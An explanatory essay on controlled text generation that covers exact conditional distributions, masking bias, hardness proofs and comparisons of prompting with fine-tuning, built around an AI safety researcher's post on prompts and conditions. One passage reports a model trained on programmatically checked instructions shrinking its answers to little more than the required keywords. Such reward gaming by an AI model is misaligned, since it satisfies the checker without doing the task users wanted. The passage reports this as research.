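# Conditions on Generated Text That Cannot Be Written as Fixed Tokens in a Prompt

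## What a prompt fixes, and three conditions it cannot fix

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible text. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates them one at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it computes for the possible next tokens. People usually steer the model with a prompt, the beginning of a text that the model then continues. But they often want the finished text to meet some requirement, such as that readers find it cheerful or that nothing violent happens anywhere in it. Researchers call such a requirement a condition or constraint, and they call making a model meet it controlled text generation.

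A prompt is a very simple condition that requires certain tokens at certain positions and leaves everything else to the model. In an August 2022 post, *Conditioning, Prompts, and Fine-Tuning*, the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn argued that many of the conditions people care about are not of this kind, and that prompting therefore cannot impose them. The claim has a short proof if it is read strictly, but it is much less secure if it is read the way most users of language models would read it, and a reader made a similar objection in the comments.

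### Texts, probabilities and conditions

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, define a language model as a probability distribution over strings, where a string is any finite sequence of tokens. Write p(x) for the probability of a whole text x. There are infinitely many texts, so the model does not store these numbers. It computes them from left to right:

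p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂) · … · p(end | x)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, and the last factor is the probability that the text stops there. Adding up p over every text that starts with the same tokens gives what Re and colleagues call the prefix probability. (Suppose the texts that begin "Once upon" have a total probability of 0.00020, and the texts that begin "Once upon a" have 0.00019. After "Once upon", the model then writes "a" with probability 0.95.)

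A prompt is usually a prefix. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) calls the set of all texts that share a given prefix a cylinder, and prompting amounts to drawing from one cylinder. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) write the probability of a continuation y after a prompt x as p(xy)/p(x), where p(x) is the prefix probability. Because p(x) is the same for every continuation, a continuation that was twice as probable as another before the prompt was fixed is still twice as probable afterwards.

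The same recipe works on paper for any condition at all. Let c(x) equal 1 if the text x has the wanted property and 0 if it lacks it. The exact conditional distribution is then

g(x) = p(x) · c(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(x) · c(x) over all texts.

The distribution g removes every text that fails the condition and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The number Z is the acceptance rate, the probability that a text from the unmodified model meets the condition. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call g the "gold model" and explain why they need it as a target. A model that always wrote the same acceptable text would meet the condition every time, but nobody would want it, so the target should also change the original model as little as possible.

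To measure the disturbance they use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which says how far one distribution q lies from another distribution p. It is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over texts drawn from q. It is zero when the two are the same and infinite when q produces texts that p never produces, and it usually changes when q and p trade places. Take any distribution q that only produces acceptable texts. On those texts p(x) equals Z · g(x), so

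KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) − log Z.

The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest, at zero, when q is g. The exact conditional distribution is therefore the closest to the original model among all distributions that never break the condition. Its distance from that model is −log Z, which is larger for rarer conditions. Kim and colleagues generated 30-token texts with a small model, Gemma-2B, and accepted only those containing the string "amazing". About one text in 435 passed, which puts the exact conditional distribution roughly 6.1 nats from the model (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms).

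How often a method meets the condition and how far it moves the model are separate measurements. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman weighed one against the other before Kim and colleagues did. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), they judged their method by the balance between satisfying the constraint and diverging from the initial model.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

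An instruction, such as "Write a story without violence", is a prefix. The model computes the probability of each next token given the instruction, just as it does after "Once upon". The output depends heavily on how developers trained the model.

*Position* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in testing base models for reasoning, uses the term "base model" only for a model that has had no training beyond pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Such a model completes text and does not follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, illustrates this with a small base model that continues an instruction like any other text. This is reasonable for a predictor because, on the web, a sentence that sets a writing exercise may well be followed by another exercise.

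To get an instruction-tuned model, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, but, as *Position* explains, only the tokens of the response count towards the error. Many developers then train the model on human preferences between responses. This further training changes the model's weights and therefore the probabilities p(x), so "the exact conditional distribution" has a definite meaning only for a specific model. For example, a base model and its instruction-tuned successor have different distributions over stories without violence.

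### Jermyn's claim, and a proof by counting

Jermyn worked with texts of a fixed length, the length of the model's context window (the stretch of tokens it can handle at once). In his account a prompt says in advance what some of those tokens are. It might fix the first four words as "Mary had a little", or the last three as "happily ever after". This is more generous than ordinary prompting, since a model that writes from left to right can continue a given beginning directly but has no equally direct way of writing towards a given ending. He then named three conditions that no such choice of tokens expresses:

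- human readers will rate the text as positive in sentiment;
- the text never involves violence;
- the text contains a valid chess game.

He offered no proof, since his aim was to draw a contrast with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. He treated fine-tuning as a Bayesian update on the desired property. The proof is easy, though, and needs only a miniature language.

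Suppose a language has three tokens, a, b and c, and every text is three tokens long. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible texts. At each position, a fixed-token condition either requires a, b or c or leaves the position free, so there are 4³ = 64 fixed-token conditions. But a condition can be any way of sorting the 27 texts into those that pass and those that fail, and there are 2²⁷ = 134,217,728 ways to do that. Nearly all conditions on these texts therefore cannot be written as fixed tokens.

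The condition "contains no c", a small version of "never involves violence", cannot be written as fixed tokens. It holds for 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of the 27 texts, while fixing zero, one, two or three tokens leaves 27, 9, 3 or 1 texts, never 8.

Some conditions cannot be written as fixed tokens even when fixing tokens would leave the same number of texts. One of Jermyn's examples is the condition that the first two tokens are the same. In the miniature language, 9 texts satisfy it, the same number that remain after fixing one token. But every token appears at every position somewhere in those 9 texts, so no position can be fixed, and fixing no position allows all 27 texts.

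This argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that the model gives every text a nonzero probability. If it never wrote c, the condition "contains no c" would be equivalent to fixing no tokens. Real models satisfy this assumption because the function that turns their internal scores into probabilities does not produce exact zeros. Kim and colleagues make the same point about fine-tuned models. It follows that conditioning on two different sets of texts always gives two different exact distributions. The second assumption is that the prompt is part of the text being judged, as it is in Jermyn's account. An instruction usually is not, since readers judge the story without the sentence that asked for it.

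Even in that case, there are too few short prompts to reproduce every condition exactly. Each prompt gives the model one distribution over continuations, so each condition needs its own prompt. The miniature language has 64,570,081 possible prompts of up to 16 tokens, but 134 million conditions on a continuation of three tokens. Allowing prompts of 17 tokens provides enough, but nothing ensures that they match the right conditions. The shortage is far greater at realistic sizes. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it wrote continuations of 24 tokens in their experiments on style. A separate prompt for every condition on such a continuation would require prompts of around 10¹¹¹ tokens.

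This result is weaker than it looks, because almost all of those conditions are arbitrary lists of texts that nobody would ask for, and the ones people do ask for tend to have short descriptions in English. Recent theorems about prompts are similar and have a similar limitation. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for certain lists of queries, no transformer (the standard design of language model) with fixed weights can give every possible set of answers with one prompt, if the prompt's length grows no faster than some power of the answers' length. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, treat the prompt as a channel with limited capacity. In their example, a patient's pain varies continuously between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale,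 so all severities within an interval of 0.1 lead to the same report. No amount of training data lets the model tell them apart, so an average error remains. However, letting the patient report two decimals would shrink that error a hundredfold. Channel capacity is therefore not the obvious obstacle for a condition with a short description.

A condition with no equivalent in fixed tokens can still be easy to sample from. To draw a text whose first two tokens are the same, one can multiply, for each token t, the probability that the model starts with t by the probability that it writes t again, pick a t in proportion to these products, and let the model continue after the repeated token. This method is exact and takes little compute. Jermyn's example of a hard condition is a text that begins with the factorization of a large composite number. The acceptable openings are definite strings of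 tokens, which anyone who knew the factors could type into the prompt, but the factors are hard to find.

### How the three examples differ

The counting argument treats every condition as a list of acceptable texts, so it does not distinguish between Jermyn's examples. The examples differ in who can write the list and in how early a partial text shows whether the finished text will be on it.

Positive sentiment is a matter of degree, judged by someone outside the text. Ziegler and colleagues had people choose the most positive of four continuations. On these choices, and on similar four-way choices between summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labelers on sentiment only 38 percent of the time. They warn that such questions have no unambiguous correct answer, particularly when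 the options are similar, and all four options came from a single model. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether people could distinguish texts that differ widely in sentiment. They do show that the condition "readers will rate it as positive" is incomplete unless it specifies which readers.

One remedy is to let c(x) be a probability, such as the chance that a randomly chosen reader rates the text x as positive. The formula for the exact conditional distribution still works, and a text that nine in ten readers rate as positive keeps three times as much of its original probability as one that three in ten rate as positive. The other remedy is a threshold, which turns a matter of degree into yes or no. Kim and colleagues wanted stories with a happy ending, so they used an automatic scorer in place of readers and accepted a story only if its last sentence scored above 0.98 for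 positive sentiment.

A non-violent text has to be non-violent at every point. A single stabbing violates the condition, and nothing later in the text can undo that. Computer scientists call a requirement with this structure a safety property. Confirming that a text meets the condition means checking all of it, because a peaceful text can turn violent in its last sentence. The condition also requires judgement, since somebody has to decide whether a boxing match or a threat counts as violence, but once they have decided, the answer for each passage is yes or no.

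For chess, the rules decide and opinion does not enter into it. The difficulty is that the legality of a move depends on everything that came before. The same few characters that record castling are legal in one game and illegal in another, if the king has moved and gone back to its square in the meantime. Also, the condition asks only that a game occur somewhere in the text. An illegal move ruins the game it belongs to, but another game could follow it, so the text as a whole has not failed until too few tokens remain for a complete game. (If the text has to consist of a legal game and nothing else, the first illegal move is fatal, and the condition behaves much more like non-violence.)

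| Condition | Who decides | Graded, or yes or no | When a failure becomes certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers rate the text as positive | A rater outside the text | Graded | After the rater has read the whole text |
| The text is never violent | A reader or classifier with a definition of violence | Yes or no, once someone has drawn the line | At the first violent passage |
| The text contains a legal chess game | The rules of chess | Yes or no | When too little room remains for a complete game |

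### The objection about chess

A reader commented that the post's claim was confusing, because one could surely prompt for such texts fairly well, for example with a prompt that opens "Below is a sequence from a chess game that begins with 1. e4". If the point was only that some conditions are hard to pin down in a finite prompt, then prompting and fine-tuning differed only in degree, but the post seemed to describe a difference in kind.

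Jermyn conceded that the chess example was not a great one. He said he had mainly been thinking of the other two, and that the best was text that never involves violence. He restated his claim as one about prompting alone, without clever sampling or filtering. He granted that enough filtering of the output can enforce any condition, but he worried about the efficiency of doing so.

Both concessions are correct. Filtering, which draws whole texts and discards the failures, leaves only the acceptable texts in their original proportions, but it takes many draws when the acceptance rate is low. His ranking of the examples is also correct, though for a reason he did not give. If the prompt counts as part of the text, a user can guarantee "contains a legal chess game" by typing out an entire game. In the miniature language, fixing the first token as c guarantees "contains a c" and still leaves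 nine possible texts. A user can guarantee "contains no c" only by writing the whole text, because the model may put a c in any position left free.

The reader then raised soft prompts, which are trained vectors that developers put in front of the input and that can match fine-tuning on large models. Jermyn answered that these vectors don't correspond to words in the vocabulary, so they do not fix any token in the text. That is a fair reading of his original claim, and it shows how much the claim depended on the word "token".

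### Two meanings of "express"

Jermyn and the reader disagreed about what it means for a prompt to "express" a condition. The reader meant that the model is likely to meet the condition when given the prompt. Jermyn's post was about conditioning in the mathematical sense, which requires the prompt to make the model produce the exact conditional distribution, with all the acceptable texts in their original proportions.

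Suppose the model gives all 27 texts in the miniature language the same probability. Eight of them contain no c, so without a prompt the model produces an acceptable text 30 percent of the time. Fixing the first token as a raises the rate to 4 in 9, or 44 percent. Fixing "aa" raises it to 67 percent, and fixing "aaa" raises it to 100 percent. Each added token makes an acceptable text more likely, but it also moves the output further from the exact conditional distribution by excluding half of the acceptable texts that were left. With "aaa", the model always produces the same text, while the exact conditional distribution includes all eight.

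The chess prompt does the same on a larger scale. A prompt that announces a game beginning with 1. e4 may well produce mostly chess, but it leaves out nearly all the variety in the exact conditional distribution. Games in that distribution also open with d4 and c4, and they appear in the middle of forum arguments, in short stories and in tournament reports as often as the original model would have put them there.

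When Kim and colleagues prompted their model to include "amazing", many more texts contained the word, but it was concentrated in the early part of the text. In the exact conditional distribution, it was spread fairly evenly. The prompted texts were also more similar to one another.

A user who also asks for the right proportions may not get them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when an instruction-tuned model was tested on whether it knew the target distribution, it came within 0.10 of the target on all five tasks. The measure was total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Knowing the proportions did not enable the model to sample in them. For most conditions on a long text, nobody could write the proportions down anyway.

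A prompt that meets the condition every time can still give badly wrong results for someone who is building a varied collection of texts, or who uses the model as a predictor to learn what usually goes along with the property. Someone who wants one cheerful story to read to a child has no reason to care about the other cheerful stories the model might have written.

Even on the strict reading, the impossibility applies only to a single prompt. A user who can choose at random among many prompts, with suitable weights, can reproduce any condition exactly. The crudest way is to make each acceptable text a prompt, with every token fixed, and to choose it with its probability under the exact conditional distribution. For "contains no c" in the miniature language, this takes eight prompts, each with a weight of one eighth. Fewer won't work, because any prompt with a free position allows a c. For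 texts of 20 tokens, it takes 2²⁰ prompts, more than a million. To set the weights, the user must already know which texts are acceptable and how probable each one is under the model.

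## Why conditions on a whole text are hard for a model that writes left to right

The exact conditional distribution, p(x) · c(x) / Z, gives probabilities for finished texts, but a language model has to choose each token before the rest of the text exists. To sample exactly from this distribution, the model would need the right probability for each possible next token. A simple rule gives these probabilities, but it includes one quantity that language models do not compute.

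### The rule for the next token

Suppose the model has written the tokens s so far. Let h(s) be the continuation probability, the probability that the finished text will meet the condition if the model completes it as usual. When s is empty, h(s) equals the acceptance rate Z. When the text is complete, h(s) is 1 if the text meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't.

The rule should give the probability that the next token is v, given s and given that the finished text will meet the condition. Like any conditional probability, this is the probability that both things happen, divided by the probability of the one taken as given. Starting from s, the model writes v and then goes on to meet the condition with probability p(v | s) · h(sv). It meets the condition by any route with probability h(s). So the new probability of v is

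g(v | s) = p(v | s) · h(sv) / h(s).

The factor h(sv)/h(s) is above 1 if writing v makes success more likely and below 1 if it makes it less likely. When the factors for a whole text are multiplied together, most terms cancel because each step's numerator is the next step's denominator. Only the last numerator, c(x), and the first denominator, Z, remain, which gives the formula for whole texts.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on making models follow a formal grammar, proves the rule and identifies it as a case of Doob's h-transform. Mathematicians have long used this construction to describe a random process given where it ends up.

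### Battles and picnics

Suppose a model writes two-word stories, and the condition is that the story contains no violence. The first word is "Battle" or "Picnic", each with probability 0.5, and neither counts as violent by itself. The second word is violent with probability 0.9 after "Battle" and 0.1 after "Picnic".

The continuation probability is 0.1 after "Battle" and 0.9 after "Picnic". Before the first word, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The rule then gives "Battle" a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1 and "Picnic" a probability of 0.9. A direct count gives the same result. Of all the stories the original model writes, 5 percent are peaceful battle stories and 45 percent are peaceful picnic stories, so 10 percent of the peaceful stories are battle stories.

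Masking is a shortcut that sets the probability of every forbidden next token to zero and rescales the rest. No first word is forbidden, so each opening keeps its probability of 0.5, and the mask acts only on the second word.

| Opening | Original model | Continuation probability | Exact conditional distribution | Masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Battle" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| "Picnic" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

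Both methods produce a peaceful story every time, but masking produces five times as many battle stories as it should. Masking also moves the output further from the original model, with a KL divergence of 1.20 nats compared with 0.69 for the exact conditional distribution.

Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, describe masking as the same rule with h set to 1 for every allowed token. Masking gives the right answer at a given step only if all the allowed tokens have the same continuation probability, as *Attention Meets Reachability* also proves. A mask records whether a partial text can still be completed acceptably, but *GrammarRL* (2026) points out that it doesn't record how probable the acceptable completions are.

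The error can be larger than in the story example. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a case with 17 valid strings, all equally probable under the model, so each should have probability 1/17. Only one of them, 00000, starts with 0. Under masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces every remaining character to be 0, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

In real text, a condition can change how probable whole sentences are before the word it concerns, and a mask misses this effect. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". The exact conditional distribution makes an opening like "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" less probable, since it tends to lead to the banned word. A mask leaves the opening as probable as before and only blocks "malaria" when it would come next. They also tried forcing "amazing" as the thirtieth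 and last token of any text that did not yet contain it. Every text then met the condition, but the result was 6.06 nats from the exact conditional distribution, almost as far as the unmodified model, because this method added the word only at the end.

### What the model computes and what it leaves out

At each step, a language model computes p(v | s) but not h(sv), which is a sum over all possible continuations of the text. With 24 tokens left to write and a vocabulary of about 50,000, there are about 10¹¹³ continuations.

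*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with a single word. To find the probability that a text of a certain length ends in "love", one has to add up the probabilities of all texts of that length that end in "love". If the model generated each word independently of the others, one could read this probability directly from the model, but the text would be nonsense. A good language model has to capture the dependence between words, which makes the sum hard to compute.

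The number of continuations alone doesn't show that computing h is infeasible, because some sums with a huge number of terms have a shortcut. For example, a formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10¹¹³. Ruling out a shortcut for h takes a proof.

### A condition as simple as a fixed length

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, give such a proof for the condition that the text ends at exactly length L, which anyone can check by counting. They show that a general method for computing this condition's acceptance rate would also solve a famous counting problem.

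The problem concerns logical formulas such as "(A or B) and not C". An assignment makes each variable true or false, and it satisfies the formula if the formula comes out true. This formula is true when C is false and at least one of A and B is true, so 3 of the 8 possible assignments satisfy it. With 3 variables one can list all the assignments, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many to list. Counting the satisfying assignments is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Nobody has found a fast method for counting satisfying assignments, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

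Pachet and Roy build a language model around the formula. For a formula with m variables, the model first writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, which form a random assignment. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the model writes the end marker. Otherwise, it writes a filler token and then the end marker. Each next-token probability is easy to compute because the model only chooses random bits and evaluates the formula once.

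If the condition is that the text ends at length m + 1, counting the end marker, the text meets it exactly when the random assignment satisfies the formula. The acceptance rate is therefore the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ᵐ, which is 3/8 in the example. Anyone who could compute this rate exactly for every such model could count the satisfying assignments of every formula.

The same construction covers a fixed number of syllables, if every token counts as one syllable. Giving up on the proportions and asking only for the single most probable text of the required length does not help either, since Pachet and Roy prove that this is NP-hard. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would find solutions to every problem whose solutions are quick to check.)

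Their model unrealistically gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, but the argument also works without the zeros. Suppose the model ends at that point with probability 0.9 after a satisfying assignment and 0.1 after any other. The acceptance rate is then 0.1 plus 0.8 times the share of satisfying assignments, so the number of satisfying assignments can be calculated from it just as easily. Meeting the condition becomes easy, because a user can force the end marker at the right place and get a text of length L every time, but generating these texts in the right proportions remains hard.

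### Fixed beginnings and fixed endings

For a fixed prefix, the rule is trivial. At each position in the prefix, only the prescribed token has a nonzero continuation probability. After the prefix, every continuation meets the condition, so h stays at 1 and the model's own probabilities are already correct. This is why ordinary prompting requires no extra computation.

Unlike a fixed prefix, a fixed suffix affects the probability of every word before it. If a story must end in "happily ever after", each word from the first onwards changes the chance of that ending, and the exact conditional distribution must account for this at every step. Filling a gap between a given beginning and a given ending combines the two cases. The beginning requires no extra computation, but Pachet and Roy prove that getting the ending exactly right by adjusting next-token probabilities requires quantities that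 are #P-hard to compute in general.

Jermyn wrote that it is easy to sample from a model given any prompt, and he counted fixed final words as prompts. His claim is correct for prefixes but fails for some fixed final words. Pachet and Roy's condition on length does not apply directly, because all texts in his setting have the same length, but a small change to their construction shows the problem. The model writes a random assignment, then ends with "after" if the assignment satisfies the formula and "before" if it does not. Fixing the final word as "after" leaves exactly the satisfying assignments, so some fixed-token conditions are as hard to sample from as the conditions Jermyn contrasted them with.

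Developers have built systems that fill gaps well. According to Pachet and Roy, the developers avoid the exact problem by training a separate model for the task or by using approximate sampling, so the systems do not generate middles with the same probabilities as the original model.

### Texts that are easy to check and hard to write

Jermyn's factorization example shows how much the difficulty of writing a text can depend on the order in which it is written. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) uses the sentence "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...". A program can produce any number of such sentences correctly by choosing two primes at random, multiplying them, and writing the product before the primes. A model that writes from left to right has to find the primes from the product, and no one knows a fast method for that when the primes are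 large.

Suppose the condition is that the sentence is true, and the model writes numbers digit by digit. After the word "are", a digit has a nonzero continuation probability h only if it begins a correct answer. Computing h for each possible digit would therefore reveal the factors one digit at a time, so computing h is at least as hard as factoring.

Kim and colleagues prove that a new model cannot always be trained to produce the exact conditional distribution directly, without computing h for the old one. Their theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Under this assumption, there is a fast left-to-right model and a quickly checkable condition whose exact conditional distribution no fast left-to-right model can produce.

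The proof uses texts that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment. For example, the assignment 110 satisfies the formula "(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)", and 010 does not. The original model writes assignments that may or may not satisfy their formulas, and the condition requires that they do. Checking a finished text is easy. But under the exact conditional distribution, a formula that no assignment satisfies never appears, because no acceptable text begins with it.

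Suppose a fast left-to-right model had this distribution. One could then give it any formula and multiply the probabilities it assigns to the formula's tokens. The product would be positive if some assignment satisfies the formula and zero otherwise. That would be a fast method for deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, which contradicts P ≠ NP.

Kim and colleagues took the idea from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021), which also uses formulas followed by satisfying assignments. It gives each such text a weight of (1/3)^(n+1), where n is the text's length. This is the text's probability under a model that writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability one third, regardless of what came before. So filtering the output of even this simple model, to keep only formulas followed by satisfying assignments, can produce a distribution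 that no standard language model matches.

Lin and colleagues also allow the model's weights to grow with the length of the text, and they place no limit on the data or computing power used to train it. This requires a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is that a moderate amount of stored information does not make these problems easy, even if preparing it took unlimited time. A large enough lookup table would solve them, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the text.

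A model can get around this limit by writing hidden text before the visible text. It could then choose two primes in the hidden text and begin the visible text with their product. Lin and colleagues prove that hidden text adds power if it comes first, but not if it comes last. But many hidden texts can lead to the same visible text, which makes the probability of the visible text hard to compute.

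### When exact look-ahead is feasible

The calculation is feasible when a short summary of the text so far is enough to determine what can follow. An example is an old-fashioned model with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, in which each word depends only on the one before it. One can find the probability that a 20-word text will contain no violent words by working backwards. One first computes, for each word in the vocabulary, the probability that the next word will be nonviolent, then uses those 1,000 numbers to compute the probability that the next two words will be, and so on. This takes about 20 million multiplications, although there are 10⁶⁰ possible texts.

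Pachet and Roy describe the general case, in which both the model and the condition have a bounded state, meaning a limited number of possible situations. A condition on length, for example, requires only a counter. A transformer, however, computes each next token from all the text before it. Its context window is finite, so the number of situations is still limited, but there are nearly as many situations as there are texts. A table of them would therefore be no shorter than the sum over texts that it replaces.

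Even for a simple model, h can be hard to compute if the condition is complicated. Nie and colleagues prove that computing h is #P-hard for general context-free grammars (the kind of rules that define nested brackets and most programming languages), even if the model picks each token independently of the others.

A condition is also easy to handle when the acceptable texts are few enough to list, unlike peaceful stories. Nie and colleagues tested this with the language model Qwen3-8B and small sets of JSON records. On sets of 3 to 24 valid strings, masking gave distributions that differed from the exact one by 0.17 to 0.68 in total variation. Computing h from the full list removed the difference, and this also worked with lists of up to 2,000 strings.

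### From worst cases to ordinary text

The hardness proofs all rely on texts with a difficult puzzle built into them. Pachet and Roy's result also applies to methods that must work for every model, including models designed around a formula, so it does not show that h is hard to compute for any particular model that people use. A story that opens with "Battle" contains no such puzzle. Most readers could guess that it will probably turn violent, and a trained model may be able to guess this about as well.

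Lin and colleagues also prove that for some distributions, no fast method with weights of moderate size can even approximate all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, however large the factor. This remains true when every text has a nonzero probability and the method may use random numbers. But these distributions are again constructed ones. Lin and colleagues say it is an open question whether most quickly checkable conditions cause the same difficulty. The question seems closely related to unsolved problems about how hard NP-complete problems are on average.

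Language models often miss a required syllable count by one, or produce a near-rhyme where a user asked for an exact rhyme. Pachet and Roy call these failures consistent with their theorems. They are, but this is weak support, because a model that had learned to count syllables badly would make the same mistakes even if the task were computationally easy. Computing acceptance rates also isn't necessary to meet such a condition, since people write twelve-syllable lines without doing so.

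Cao and Vempala prove a contrasting result for recurrent networks, an older design of language model that carries a running memory from token to token. Training such a network to minimize its next-token error can make its output so similar to the training text that no checker of limited size that looks at k tokens at a time can tell the two apart by more than a chosen margin. If the training texts were samples from the exact conditional distribution, the network's output would therefore come close to that distribution, at least as far as such checkers can tell.

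This is encouraging for conditions that show up within a short passage, but the guarantee has limits. It assumes that training finds the minimum, and a violent scene in one story out of a thousand could fall within the margin. The theorem's bound on computing time also grows faster than exponentially with k, which is why the theorem doesn't contradict the factoring example.

The smaller h is, the more accurate its estimate has to be. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the truth, the next-token distribution is within δ/(h̄ − δ) of the exact one in total variation, where h̄ is the average continuation probability of the allowed tokens under masking. In the two-word story, h̄ is 0.5. Estimates of 0.2 for "Battle" and 0.8 for "Picnic" would each be off by 0.1, and the story would open with a battle 20 percent of the time instead of 10. That is a total variation distance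 of 0.1, which is tolerable and well within the guaranteed 0.25. If only one continuation in a thousand were acceptable, errors of 0.1 would make the estimates useless.

Nie and colleagues studied strings of 16 brackets that must be correctly paired and nested at most three deep. Without restrictions on its tokens, Qwen3-8B produces a valid string with a probability of only about 10⁻⁷. Masking the tokens that would break the rules made every string valid, but it didn't reproduce the exact distribution, which is the model's own distribution limited to valid strings. The total variation distance between the two was 0.996, and the maximum is 1.

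## Describing the condition in words

Most people who want a story without violence ask for one in the prompt. The request is an ordinary prefix, so the model can continue it without calculating anything about the rest of the text. How close the output comes to the exact conditional distribution depends on how the model has learned to respond to such requests, and base models respond quite differently from instruction-tuned ones.

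### What the words condition on

Given an instruction w, the model writes a text x with probability p(x | w), which depends on how well x fits as a continuation of w. The calculation does not check whether x has the requested property. The instruction therefore gives the exact conditional distribution only if adding w multiplies the probability of every acceptable text by the same factor, 1/Z, and reduces the probability of every other text to zero. Here Z is the total probability of the acceptable texts without the instruction.

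A base model treats an instruction as evidence about the kind of document in which the instruction appears. In the earlier example of two-word stories, half the stories are peaceful, and a tenth of the peaceful ones open with "Battle". Suppose that some stories in the training data had the heading "No violence". It appeared on one in ten peaceful picnic stories, because publishers put it on children's books, but on only one in a hundred peaceful battle stories. It also appeared by mistake on one in a hundred violent picnic stories.

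A model that has learned these frequencies writes a peaceful story 98.9 percent of the time after the heading, up from 50 percent. But only 1.1 percent of its peaceful stories open with "Battle", instead of the correct 10 percent. The model has correctly learned which stories carry the label, but those stories are not a representative sample of the peaceful ones.

Real base models do something similar. When Kim and colleagues wanted Gemma-2B to use the word "amazing", they tried prompts such as "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'." One of the resulting texts introduces the "3 most amazing facts about marine animals" and then turns into a list of words like "paragraph" and "extension". The writing is poor, but it is a fair guess at how a web page about sentences and keywords might continue.

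### Compliance as a trained skill

According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the extra training that makes a model follow instructions began with two projects. The first produced FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights, trained on more than 60 tasks that were each described by an instruction. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 kinds of task that neither model had been trained on. The second produced InstructGPT, which was trained on demonstrations and then on human ratings. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

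After such training, p(x | w) depends less on what usually follows those words on the web and more on what the trainers rewarded, typically answers that are good and do what the user asked. The reward for an answer doesn't depend on how probable the other acceptable answers remain, so a model can become very compliant while its range of answers shrinks.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a public set of instructions that a program can check, such as using a given keyword. The reward reached its maximum by step 180. Over the same period, the median answer to a separate set of prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and by step 390 it was 18. Some answers contained little more than the required words. The shrinking answers still met the conditions as written, which was all the program could check. The problem did not appear with the researchers'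 own training set, in which most of the reward depends on covering the requested content. However, they were comparing their own product with a rival, and the two sets also differ in topics.

### Prompting compared with training

Kim and colleagues measured how far prompted texts lie from the exact conditional distribution by comparing them with samples from that distribution. To get these samples, they drew about a million texts from each of two models and kept those that met the condition. This left around 2,300 texts containing "amazing" from Gemma-2B and around 5,000 stories with happy endings.

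The stories came from a version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fine-tuned on short everyday stories. It had to continue five sad openings, such as one about an uncle who can't afford health care and falls ill, and the last sentence of each story had to pass the automatic scorer for positive sentiment. About one story in 200 met this condition.

Kim and colleagues then tried three ways to get a model to meet each condition more often. The first was prompting. The second was supervised fine-tuning, in which they drew texts from the original model, discarded those that failed the condition and trained the model on the rest. The third was distributional policy gradient (DPG), which draws texts from the model being trained and makes each acceptable one more probable, by an amount proportional to p(x)/q(x), where p is the original model and q is the current version. The increase is larger for texts that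 the current version writes too rarely than for those it writes too often, which steers the acceptable texts towards their original proportions.

The output of every method went through the same filter, so every accepted text met the condition. What remained to compare was the cost of filtering and the proportions of the texts that survived it. A short formula connects the two. Let A be the acceptance rate of the prompted or trained model q, and let f be the distribution of its accepted texts, so that f(x) = q(x)/A for any acceptable text. Averaging log(g(x)/q(x)) over texts drawn from the exact conditional distribution g gives

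KL(g‖q) = KL(g‖f) − log A.

The first term on the right is the distortion that filtering cannot remove, and the second measures how many texts it must discard. For the unmodified Gemma-2B, the distortion is zero, so its distance of 6.1 nats comes entirely from the second term.

Prompting raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the accepted texts were far from the exact conditional distribution. Supervised fine-tuning came closer to that distribution but then stopped improving, partly because it had too few training examples: 800,000 draws from Gemma-2B yield only about 1,840 acceptable texts. This shortage affects DPG less because the share of usable draws grows as the model improves.

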